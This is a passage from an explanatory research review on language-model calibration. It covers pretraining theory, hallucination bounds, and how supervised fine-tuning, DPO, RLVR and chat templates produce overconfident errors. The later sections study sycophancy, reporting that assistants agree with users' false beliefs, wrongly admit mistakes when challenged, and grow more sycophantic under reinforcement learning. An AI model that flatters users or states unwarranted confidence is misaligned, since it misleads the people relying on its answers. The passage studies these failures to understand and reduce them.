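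With chain-of-thought, the tuned models in the table were better calibrated than the base models, so tuning doesn't worsen calibration in every setting. The tuned models were still miscalibrated in many settings, and usually overconfident. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration once training stops minimising cross-entropy loss on text, but it doesn't predict overconfidence. A comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter Mistral models fits the theory. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning, which still minimises cross-entropy loss, were better calibrated than a version that also had DPO.

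Base models that used chain-of-thought were underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 written solutions to a problem reach the correct answer and the other 20 contain various mistakes. The correct answer wins the vote, but the semantic confidence is only 60%. If this happened on every problem, the model would have an accuracy of 100% and a calibration error of 0.40. The 60% would still be a fair forecast for someone who reads a single solution, because 60% of the solutions are right.

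Training doesn't remove this gap because, to favour the winning answer, the model would have to predict that answer from the first word of its reasoning. It usually can't do so until it has worked through the problem. Many current models reason at length before they answer, so pretraining alone gives little reason to expect their final answers to be calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the self-prediction condition directly. They used LoRA to train each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict its own distribution of final answers from the question alone, which requires no answer key. On GSM8K, the models whose answers were easy to predict this way were also well calibrated. But there were only 15 combinations of model and answer style, and almost all the badly calibrated ones used chain-of-thought, so the correlation mostly reflects the poor calibration of chain-of-thought answers.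 The exception is more informative, because the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) was hard to predict and poorly calibrated when it answered in sentences without chain-of-thought.

### Calibration to text and calibration to fact

The "right answer" in the proof is whatever answer the training text contains, because the loss measures only how well the model predicts that text. The model will be calibrated against an answer key only where the answers in the text match the key.

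Suppose 70% of the passages that answer "Are bats blind?" say yes, which is false, and 30% say no. The table shows the average loss on these passages for three models.

| Probability given to "yes" | Loss on the text, in nats |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.611 |
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 10% | 1.643 |

Training pushes the model towards giving the wrong answer a probability of 70%, where it is perfectly calibrated to the text and moving towards the truth would raise its loss. On a set of questions like this one, it would be 70% confident and never right, so its ECE against the answer key would be 0.70.

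An ordinary calibration test could easily hide a model's errors on misconceptions. Suppose a model is 70% confident on each of 100 questions. On 90 of them, the training text agrees with the answer key, and the model gets 63 right. The other ten are about misconceptions, and it gets them all wrong. Its overall accuracy is 63%, seven points below its confidence, which looks like mild overconfidence.

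The prompt also matters, because the model predicts what comes next in that particular text. A prompt with five correctly solved examples looks like a quiz with an answer key, and the next answer in a key is probably correct even if most people believe something else. This may be one reason why calibration to text and calibration to fact are so close in published tests. Nakkiran and colleagues expect question sets built on misconceptions, such as TruthfulQA, to be an exception, but Kadavath and colleagues' large models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the answer options.

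A controlled experiment suggests that pretraining favours truth a little, but mainly when errors are unsystematic. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured the probability a model gave the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

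When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, put 59.0% on the correct solution. When all the errors of a type followed a single false rule, the models put between 43.5% and 48.8% on it, so they showed no preference for the truth. The shortfall below 50% came mostly from the false solutions being slightly shorter. With one false rule of a different design, 55.6% went to the correct solution, so consistent errors don't always remove the preference for the truth. The models were tiny and the texts artificial, but a popular misconception is closer to the single false rule than to random error, because many people make the same mistake.

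### Facts that appear only once

Calibration can also require a base model to state falsehoods even when its training text contains none. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove this for arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from any rule, such as what a stranger had for lunch.

Suppose ten training documents each give one person's birthday. Four are about Ana, three are about Ben, and three other people appear once each. Three of the ten documents therefore give a birthday that the other nine don't, which suggests that about 30% of future documents will give a birthday that isn't in the training set (the Good–Turing estimate).

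A model that repeated only the birthdays it had seen would never be wrong. But it would give those birthdays a total probability of 100%, when only about 70% of future documents will contain them. To be calibrated, it has to put about 30% of its probability on birthdays it hasn't seen. It has no information about those dates, so nearly all the unseen birthdays it generates will be false.

The theorem makes this precise. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

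$$\text{false statements} \;\ge\; \text{facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the share of the model's statements that are false, and "facts seen once" is the number of such facts divided by the number of documents, $n$. The quantity $e^{-s}$ is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to plausible false ones.

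The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples, that each contains at most one fact and no errors, and that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. It also assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency. Kalai and Vempala relax this last condition in other versions. The weakest of these versions has an error term that grows with the number of documents, and *Innovation* (2026) gives the corpus size above which that version guarantees nothing.

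Even the main version is weak for birthdays. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so at 99% certainty the third term is about 0.82, which outweighs the others. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a tighter version that also covers prompts and replies of "I don't know". If there are 100 million training examples and a fifth of them are the only mention of someone's birthday, this bound is about $0.20 - 0.005 - 0.015 = 0.18$, minus any miscalibration. A well-calibrated base model would then get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong.

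They expect miscalibration to be small after pretraining for much the same reason as Nakkiran and colleagues. Their measure of miscalibration equals the slope of the loss as one rescales the probabilities the model gives its likelier statements, so a model with a large value could easily lower its loss. A small value is a weaker requirement than a low ECE, because the measure tests calibration at only one threshold.

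The theorem doesn't make falsehoods unavoidable in general. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent references to papers that its training text mentions many times. A model could also avoid errors by answering a fixed list of questions and replying "I don't know" to all others. That model would be miscalibrated in Kalai and colleagues' sense. Post-training could in principle produce something like it, although most benchmarks reward guessing.

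Making calibration worse can therefore reduce the number of false statements, as Miao and Kearns (2025) showed experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on facts about films. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. They then repeated a small share of the training examples, sometimes only 5%, to make the models overconfident about them. This reduced false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tested.

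This is another reason not to treat higher calibration error after tuning as a loss of truthfulness. Kalai and Vempala suggest that GPT-4's calibration plots fit this trade-off. They acknowledge that the fit is loose, because the plots show confidence in lettered answers and the theorem concerns statements a model generates freely.

Repeated sampling also helps separate falsehoods that come from missing facts from misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a tuned model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model that spread its probability evenly over the calendar would have a semantic confidence of about 0.3% and would be right about 0.3% of the time, so it would be calibrated even though nearly every reply was false. A user who sampled it several times would at least see that the replies disagreed. On the question about bats,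 seven replies in ten would agree on the wrong answer, and the user couldn't tell from the samples that it wasn't a true answer held with the same confidence.

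## Which stage of post-training damages calibration

Calibration can get worse at any stage of post-training, including stages that use no human preferences. Some developers release a model's weights after each stage, so researchers can ask every version the same questions. These comparisons suggest that how much a stage harms calibration depends heavily on the training recipe, and that some of the overconfidence comes from the chat format.

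### Confident errors in five model pairs

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with versions that had gone through post-training. Each model answered 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, a set that covers many obscure people and places. The researchers took a model's confidence to be the geometric mean of the probabilities $p_t$ of the $T$ tokens in its answer:

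$$\bar{p} = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Big)^{1/T}$$

They then counted confident errors, which are wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%. Confidence here is the mean token probability, so a three-token answer can meet the threshold with a total probability of only $0.95^3$, or about 86%.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned |
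|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 0.097 | 0.378 | 52.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 0.042 | 0.400 | 45.9% | 37.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 0.018 | 0.262 | 55.3% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 0.017 | 0.264 | 57.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 0.066 | 0.371 | 51.0% | 43.4% |

Confident errors increased 10- to 35-fold. In one, the tuned Qwen3-8B said with 98.7% confidence that the capital of Saskatchewan is Saskatoon, when it is Regina. Of 500 confident errors the researchers sorted by type, 44% were answers closely related to the right one, such as another writer of spy novels, and 32% were more famous or typical answers. Raters had no reason to prefer Saskatoon to Regina, so mistakes like this don't suggest that the model had learned to say what people want to hear, though raters may still have rewarded the confidence.

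The fall in accuracy is suspicious because the researchers scored answers by matching them against lists of accepted names, which may penalise chat-style replies. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors and confirmed that 493 were wrong, so string matching probably created few of those errors. But they didn't check the less confident answers, which also affect accuracy and ECE.

The paper's appendix also contradicts its main results. In the appendix, Mistral-7B's accuracy rises with tuning, from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA, and the two base scores can't average to the 52.3% in the main results. Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise from 92 to 924, which is a tenfold increase, not 35-fold. Both sets of results show confident errors rising at least tenfold for every model they cover, so the direction of the change is fairly reliable, but its exact size is not.

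### From base model to verifiable rewards

Huang and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after each stage of its training. The last column gives the entropy of the first token in the answer, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong | First-token entropy, in nats |
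|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% of questions | 63 answers | 4% | 3.63 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 258 | 8% | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 621 | 12% | 2.15 |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 852 | 13% | 1.94 |

If a model is calibrated, no more than about 5% of the answers it gives with over 95% confidence should be wrong. Only the base model meets this standard. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest proportional increase in these confident errors, about fourfold, and DPO caused the largest absolute increase.

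Confident answers, correct and incorrect together, became about four times as common over the whole sequence. If they had stayed as reliable as the base model's, confident errors would have risen from 63 to about 265. They rose to 852 because confident answers also became less reliable. Answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so changes in length don't explain the trend. Each stage started from the one before, so the figures don't show what DPO or RLVR would have done to the base model directly.

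RLVR rewarded answers that passed an automatic check, so the increase after this stage shows that overconfidence can grow without any human rater preferring it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes the same effect in Qwen3-8B. Training on mathematics problems with checkable answers improved accuracy, but a measure of calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The test was the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, so the size of the change is uncertain.

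A second sequence, from Mistral-7B to the chat model Zephyr, is harder to interpret. The base model made 186 confident errors, the version after supervised fine-tuning made 13, and the version after DPO made 655. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to answer in full sentences, where uncertainty about wording lowers the average token probability, so the drop to 13 may not mean that the model became better calibrated. With the threshold at 80%, the fine-tuned model made more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). Zephyr's wrong answers averaged 41 tokens, so its confidence score also depends heavily on wording.

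*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) used the same two sequences but counted the questions for which all ten sampled answers fell into one group of similar answers. Out of 200 TruthfulQA questions, there were 0 with the Mistral base model, 3 after supervised fine-tuning and 8 after DPO. For Tülu 3, the counts were 0, 0 and 1. These counts are too small to show much about the individual stages. But the count for Qwen3-14B rose from 2 before post-training to 57 after it, so the model and recipe seem to matter more than whether the recipe includes DPO.

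Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always harm calibration either. *Know When You're Wrong* compares three ways of training an already tuned Qwen3-4B model on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning gave an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879, while reinforcement learning gave an AUROC of 0.809 and DPO showed a similar pattern. The account of pretraining above also applies to supervised fine-tuning, and this result fits it because the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test. Tülu 3's supervised stage used a general mix of prompts and responses, so there is less reason to expect good calibration on obscure trivia.

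When a model reasons before answering, the effect of a training stage also depends on when researchers measure its confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning left a model poorly calibrated before it began its chain of thought, but that the same model's confidence after it finished reasoning was the most useful for picking out reliable answers.

### The chat format and the ownership effect

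Developers usually train and run chat models with a template, which marks where each turn begins and who is speaking. Huang and colleagues removed the template for three tuned models to see how much of the overconfidence came from it.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
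| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the tuned models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as the base models. (The paper's introduction gives 4.1 to 6.0, which leaves out Mistral-7B.) The researchers conclude that the changes to the weights account for most of the problem, but their numbers don't really support this. Removing the template eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. The comparison also isn't like for like, because the base models saw an instruction and two solved examples, while the tuned models without the template saw only the question.

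Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They gave the same MMLU prompts to the base and tuned models in six pairs from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, then tested the tuned models again with the chat template. The table shows the averages, with ECE and Brier scores calculated over all four options, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

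| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Tuned, same prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Tuned, with chat template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Post-training added about 13 points to ECE, and the template added about 3 more. Accuracy rose both times, so lost knowledge can't explain the worse calibration. String matching can't have affected the scores either, because the models chose between lettered options. On the same prompt, ECE rose by only 2 points in Llama 3.1 70B but by 32 points in Gemma 3 4B. The study compares only the start and end of post-training, so it can't show which stage was responsible.

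Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the ownership effect, which is how much higher a probability tuned models assign to an answer when it appears as their own. They showed each model the four options to a question one at a time and asked how likely each option was to be correct. The option appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given that answer, or in the user's message. The averages for the six models are below, with the base models' ECE for comparison.

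| How the model gave its confidence | Extra confidence in its "own" answer | ECE, "own" answer | ECE, user's message | ECE, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.096 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.393 |
| Words, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.340 |

Only one of the four options can be right, so a consistent model's confidence in them would add up to 100%. The average total was at least 198% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and at least 135% when they came from the user. GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with 8 to 22 points of extra confidence depending on the method. The effect also appeared on school math problems, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options.

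The researchers suggest that a model implicitly takes the fact that it gave an answer as evidence that the answer is right. This would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but the experimenters wrote all four answers into its turn, so the extra confidence must come from how the prompt presents the answer. Part of it may come from a small difference in wording, because the prompts that asked for a percentage or a phrase referred to "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

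Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast this with sycophancy, which should make a model more confident in the user's answers. But the user in these prompts supplies an answer without claiming to believe it, so a sycophantic model would have little to agree with. The results are better evidence about how to measure confidence. Putting the model's answer in a user message reduces overconfidence without retraining, although the base models remained better calibrated on two of the three methods.

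### Whether the damage is only sharpening

In 2022, adjusting the temperature repaired the calibration of Anthropic's preference-tuned model, which suggested that tuning had mostly made its probabilities too extreme. A temperature adjustment can undo that kind of damage, but if tuning also makes it harder to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, the adjustment won't restore that information.

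Huang and colleagues looked for such a loss with semantic entropy, a measure that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested as a way to detect errors. Like semantic confidence, it uses sampled answers grouped by meaning, here with two answers in the same group if each implies the other. With $P(c \mid x)$ as the probability of group $c$ given the question $x$, semantic entropy is

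$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

The semantic entropy is about 0.80 nats for the earlier split of seven replies for Paris, two for Rome and one for Berlin. It would be zero if all ten replies meant Paris. A high value is a sign that the model may be making up its answer.

Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51, close to chance, on tuned ones. Farquhar and colleagues had earlier found an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of task and model, all with chat or instruction-tuned models. The results most likely conflict because the studies selected answers differently. Huang and colleagues' detailed results for tuned models cover only answers with at least 95% confidence, where there is little disagreement left to measure. Farquhar and colleagues tested answers at all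 levels of confidence, and they say the method can't catch errors a model makes consistently.

Sharpening alone could also make semantic entropy fail. Suppose a base model gives its answer 70% on one question and 90% on another, each question has only one other possible answer, and tuning raises the odds to the fifth power. The two confidences become 98.6% and 99.998%. Ten samples will then all agree 87% of the time on the first question and almost always on the second. Semantic entropy computed from those samples will usually be zero for both questions, although the model's exact probabilities still rank them in the correct order, as they did before tuning.

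Huang and colleagues also resampled confident errors from Mistral-7B at a temperature of 0.7, and 68.4% of them recurred. This is weak evidence of any further damage because the recurrence largely reflects the model's high confidence. An answer with a probability of 95% will come up in most samples whether it is true or false. At a temperature of 1, the share fell to 44.1%, but the correct answer appeared only 12.4% of the time, so the added variation mostly produced other wrong answers.

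The researchers then examined the network's intermediate layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer. This roughly shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the gap between the top two logits stayed below about 0.3 for the first 26 layers. It then grew past 4 within a few layers, in favor of the wrong answer.

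Confident correct answers showed the same late growth, and so did the base model's few confident errors. Some growth is unavoidable, because giving one token 95% and a single rival 5% requires a logit gap of $\ln 19$, or about 2.9. The result shows where in the network confidence appears, but it doesn't help recognise errors.

Other measurements suggest that the tuned models kept some information about their errors. Among answers with at least 95% confidence, the entropy of the final token probabilities separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69 in Mistral-7B and 0.73 in Qwen3-8B. The AUROC for agreement between repeated samples was only 0.54 and 0.52. When Mistral-7B was confidently wrong on familiar TriviaQA facts, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 6, so it was often still among the more likely tokens. On PopQA, the median rank was 42, possibly because the model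 had not learned many of those answers.

Even if tuning damages calibration only through sharpening, a single temperature may not repair it everywhere, because tuning can sharpen answers to different kinds of question by different amounts. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, using multiple-choice questions and four tuned models. Results for two of the models are below. Alpaca is a general set of instructions and responses.

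| Model | ECE, no adjustment | Temperature fitted on Alpaca | Temperature fitted on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

A temperature fitted on similar questions removed most of the error, as in 2022, but one fitted on Alpaca made Tülu 3's calibration worse. The two data sets differ in format as well as subject, which may explain why Kadavath and colleagues could use one temperature for three tests. These results fit uneven sharpening fairly well, but they don't show whether tuning also made the models worse at ranking their answers. Comparing token probabilities on all answers before and after tuning would be a more direct test.

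### A limit on the preference margin

Huang and colleagues blame part of the sharpening on the DPO loss. For each pair of answers, let $m$ be $\beta$ times the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. The loss and its slope are

$$L = -\ln \sigma(m), \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = -\sigma(-m)$$

The magnitude of the loss slope is 0.5 when $m$ is 0 and about 0.018 when $m$ is 4. It never reaches zero, so if a pair has only one label, training can always lower the loss a little by increasing $m$. The ideal solution to preference tuning has finite odds because it assumes a finite gap in reward, but we can't tell how large that gap is from a single label.

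Their bounded version of DPO stops rewarding the model for a larger margin once $m$ reaches a limit $M$:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(\min(m, M)\big), \qquad M = 3.8\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{H_{\text{ref}}}{\ln |V|}\right)$$

Here $H_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's first-token entropy and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The limit is lower where the starting model was less certain. For Mistral-7B, the limit falls from 3.8 at zero entropy to about 2.8 at an entropy of 3 nats.

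The researchers trained an already tuned Mistral-7B on 3,000 preference pairs, going through the same pairs up to ten times.

| Passes through the data | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, bounded | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, bounded | ECE, DPO | ECE, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% | 0.391 | 0.332 |
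| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 0.410 | 0.363 |

The paper's headline 35.3% reduction in confident errors was measured after eight training passes. After one pass, the reduction was only 2.4%, and ordinary DPO had barely raised the number of confident errors from the initial 1,615. The limit therefore mostly prevented the extra harm from repeated training on a small data set. It removed few of the confident errors the model already had, and ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363 with the limit. In Qwen3-8B, ordinary DPO caused no runaway growth in the gap between the top logits, and the limit made little difference.

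## Rewards for confidence and agreement

Preference tuning can worsen calibration by making a model more confident in the answers it already favours, or by shifting it to different answers that raters prefer. Only a shift towards answers that raters prefer at the expense of truth counts as approval-seeking, and whether this happens depends on what the reward favours.

### How a reward changes the odds

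For a single prompt, RLHF looks for the distribution $\pi$ over answers $y$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure of drift from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that the penalty uses. The solution, which Rafailov and colleagues took as their starting point, is

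$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\ln Z$, and put the result into the objective:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $J$ is highest at $\pi = \pi^*$.

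Now suppose the reward for each answer is the log-probability that the starting model gave it, $r(y) = \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

This only sharpens the distribution. With $\beta = 2/3$, the exponent is 2.5, and a temperature of 2.5 undoes the distortion. Raters don't compute log-probabilities, but if they tend to prefer typical, familiar-sounding answers, their preferences would have a similar effect.

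Other rewards can depend on what the answer says. Suppose a base model assigns 60% probability to the right answer and 40% to a wrong one, $\beta$ is 0.5, and one answer's reward is higher by 1. Tuning multiplies that answer's odds by $e^{1/0.5} \approx 7.4$.

| Answer with the higher reward | Right answer after tuning | Wrong answer after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 92% | 8% |
| The wrong one, because it agrees with the user | 17% | 83% |

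In both rows the model is far more confident in its top answer than before, but only the reward for agreement changes which answer that is.

The wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one once the reward gap exceeds $\beta$ times the log of the base model's odds in favor of the right answer. That threshold is only 0.20 in this example, but it would be 1.47 if the base model had given the right answer 95% probability. A reward for agreement therefore causes errors mainly on questions where the model was already unsure.

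Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend this to prompts with many possible replies. If $p$ is the share of the starting model's replies that agree with a user's false belief, tuning changes that share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

where each $m$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the agreeing or the correcting replies. Sycophancy rises exactly when $m_{\text{agree}}$ is larger. In the example above, the formula gives a rise of 43 points, from 40% to 83%.

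Because the average is of an exponential, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose every correction earns 0.5, while one agreeing reply in ten earns 3 and the others earn nothing. Corrections have the higher average reward (0.5 against 0.3), and weak tuning with $\beta = 10$ slightly reduces agreement. With $\beta = 0.5$, the rare high-reward replies make up most of the exponential average for agreement, and agreement increases. A higher average reward for corrections therefore doesn't rule out sycophancy.

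### Higher rewards for stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models give higher rewards to replies that express more confidence. They used RewardBench, which contains pairs of replies in which one is known to be better, and added a confidence score to the end of each reply. In one test they gave one copy of a reply a random score from 7 to 10 and an identical copy a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave the more confident copy a higher reward, whether the reply was good or bad. When the better reply had the low score and the worse reply had the high one, the reward models gave the worse reply the higher reward much more often than they had without scores.

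The comparison is strong evidence of a bias because the replies differed only in their stated confidence. To see how the bias affects training, Leng and colleagues tuned Llama3-8B in several ways with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF. The table shows the calibration and discrimination of the confidence each model stated when it answered directly.

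| Training | SciQ, ECE | SciQ, AUROC | CommonsenseQA, ECE | CommonsenseQA, AUROC | TruthfulQA, ECE | TruthfulQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.093 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.589 | 0.461 | 0.551 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.068 | 0.651 | 0.173 | 0.582 | 0.425 | 0.544 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 0.096 | 0.505 | 0.222 | 0.511 | 0.548 | 0.525 |
| PPO-M | 0.027 | 0.612 | 0.121 | 0.557 | 0.399 | 0.581 |
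| PPO-C | 0.032 | 0.589 | 0.046 | 0.584 | 0.349 | 0.486 |

Ordinary PPO lowered Llama3-8B's ECE in nine of twelve comparisons with the fine-tuned model, although the paper says that it harms calibration. For Mistral-7B, it mostly raised ECE slightly when the model answered directly. The prompts in ordinary PPO didn't ask for a confidence score, so the bias could have little effect. The third row is better evidence of the bias's effect, because a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a score and the reward model was the same. ECE rose above that of ordinary PPO on all three tests, and the stated confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

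PPO-M and PPO-C are the researchers' corrections. For PPO-M, they retrained the reward model to favour high confidence on replies that people had preferred and low confidence on replies that people had rejected. PPO-C keeps the reward model and changes the calculation. It removes the stated confidence $s$ (on a scale from 0 to 1), scores the bare reply as $\hat{r}$, and compares this with a running average $\bar{r}$ of recent scores:

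$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

If a reply scores 1 above the average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to its reward and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. If it scores 1 below the average, the signs reverse.

Both methods reduced ECE on all three tests, but neither consistently improved AUROC over ordinary PPO. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from stating lower confidence in general rather than from recognising errors. Both methods also reward replies according to human preferences, unlike rewards that score confidence against an answer key. A model could do well under either method by being confident whenever people would approve of its answer, which on science questions would look the same as being confident when it is right.

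Overconfidence can also arise when raters don't care about confidence at all. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* blames preference collapse, in which the tuned model favours the preferred reply $y_w$ over the rejected reply $y_l$ by more than people do:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

Suppose 70% of raters prefer one of two replies to which the base model assigns equal probability. The usual reward model represents this as a reward gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. If the KL penalty has weight $\beta = 1$, the tuned model gives the preferred reply a probability of 70%, which matches the raters. With $\beta = 0.5$ the probability is 84%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is more than 99.9%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traces this bias to the KL penalty and proposes a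 different penalty that would make the model match the raters' preferences.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* suggests that preference collapse, the tendency to favor one of two replies almost exclusively, carries over to multiple-choice questions. Four models tuned with RLHF or DPO had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.142 and 0.201. Fine-tuning them on 3,000 questions with correct answers lowered the ECEs to between 0.024 and 0.065, and accuracy rose slightly in each model. The experiment shows that the miscalibration is reversible, but it doesn't directly test whether preference collapse caused it.

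### Whether raters prefer agreement

A bias towards agreement would have to come from the training data or the reward. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic in several ways. They praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. Their accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

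To test whether human preferences encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons Anthropic collected for training. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6 points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

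The same study also used prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Claude 2's preference model, the reward model from its training, scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the sycophantic replies gave reasons and a similar preference model had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. These workers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up.

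Optimising against this preference model had mixed effects. When the researchers sampled up to 32 replies and kept the one with the highest score, the assistant agreed less often with users' wrong answers. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 increasingly gave sycophantic feedback and repeated users' mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences can't be the whole explanation.

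*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated justified from unjustified agreement in three preference datasets. A language model judged whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply endorsed it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable reply was preferred than the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries.

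| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

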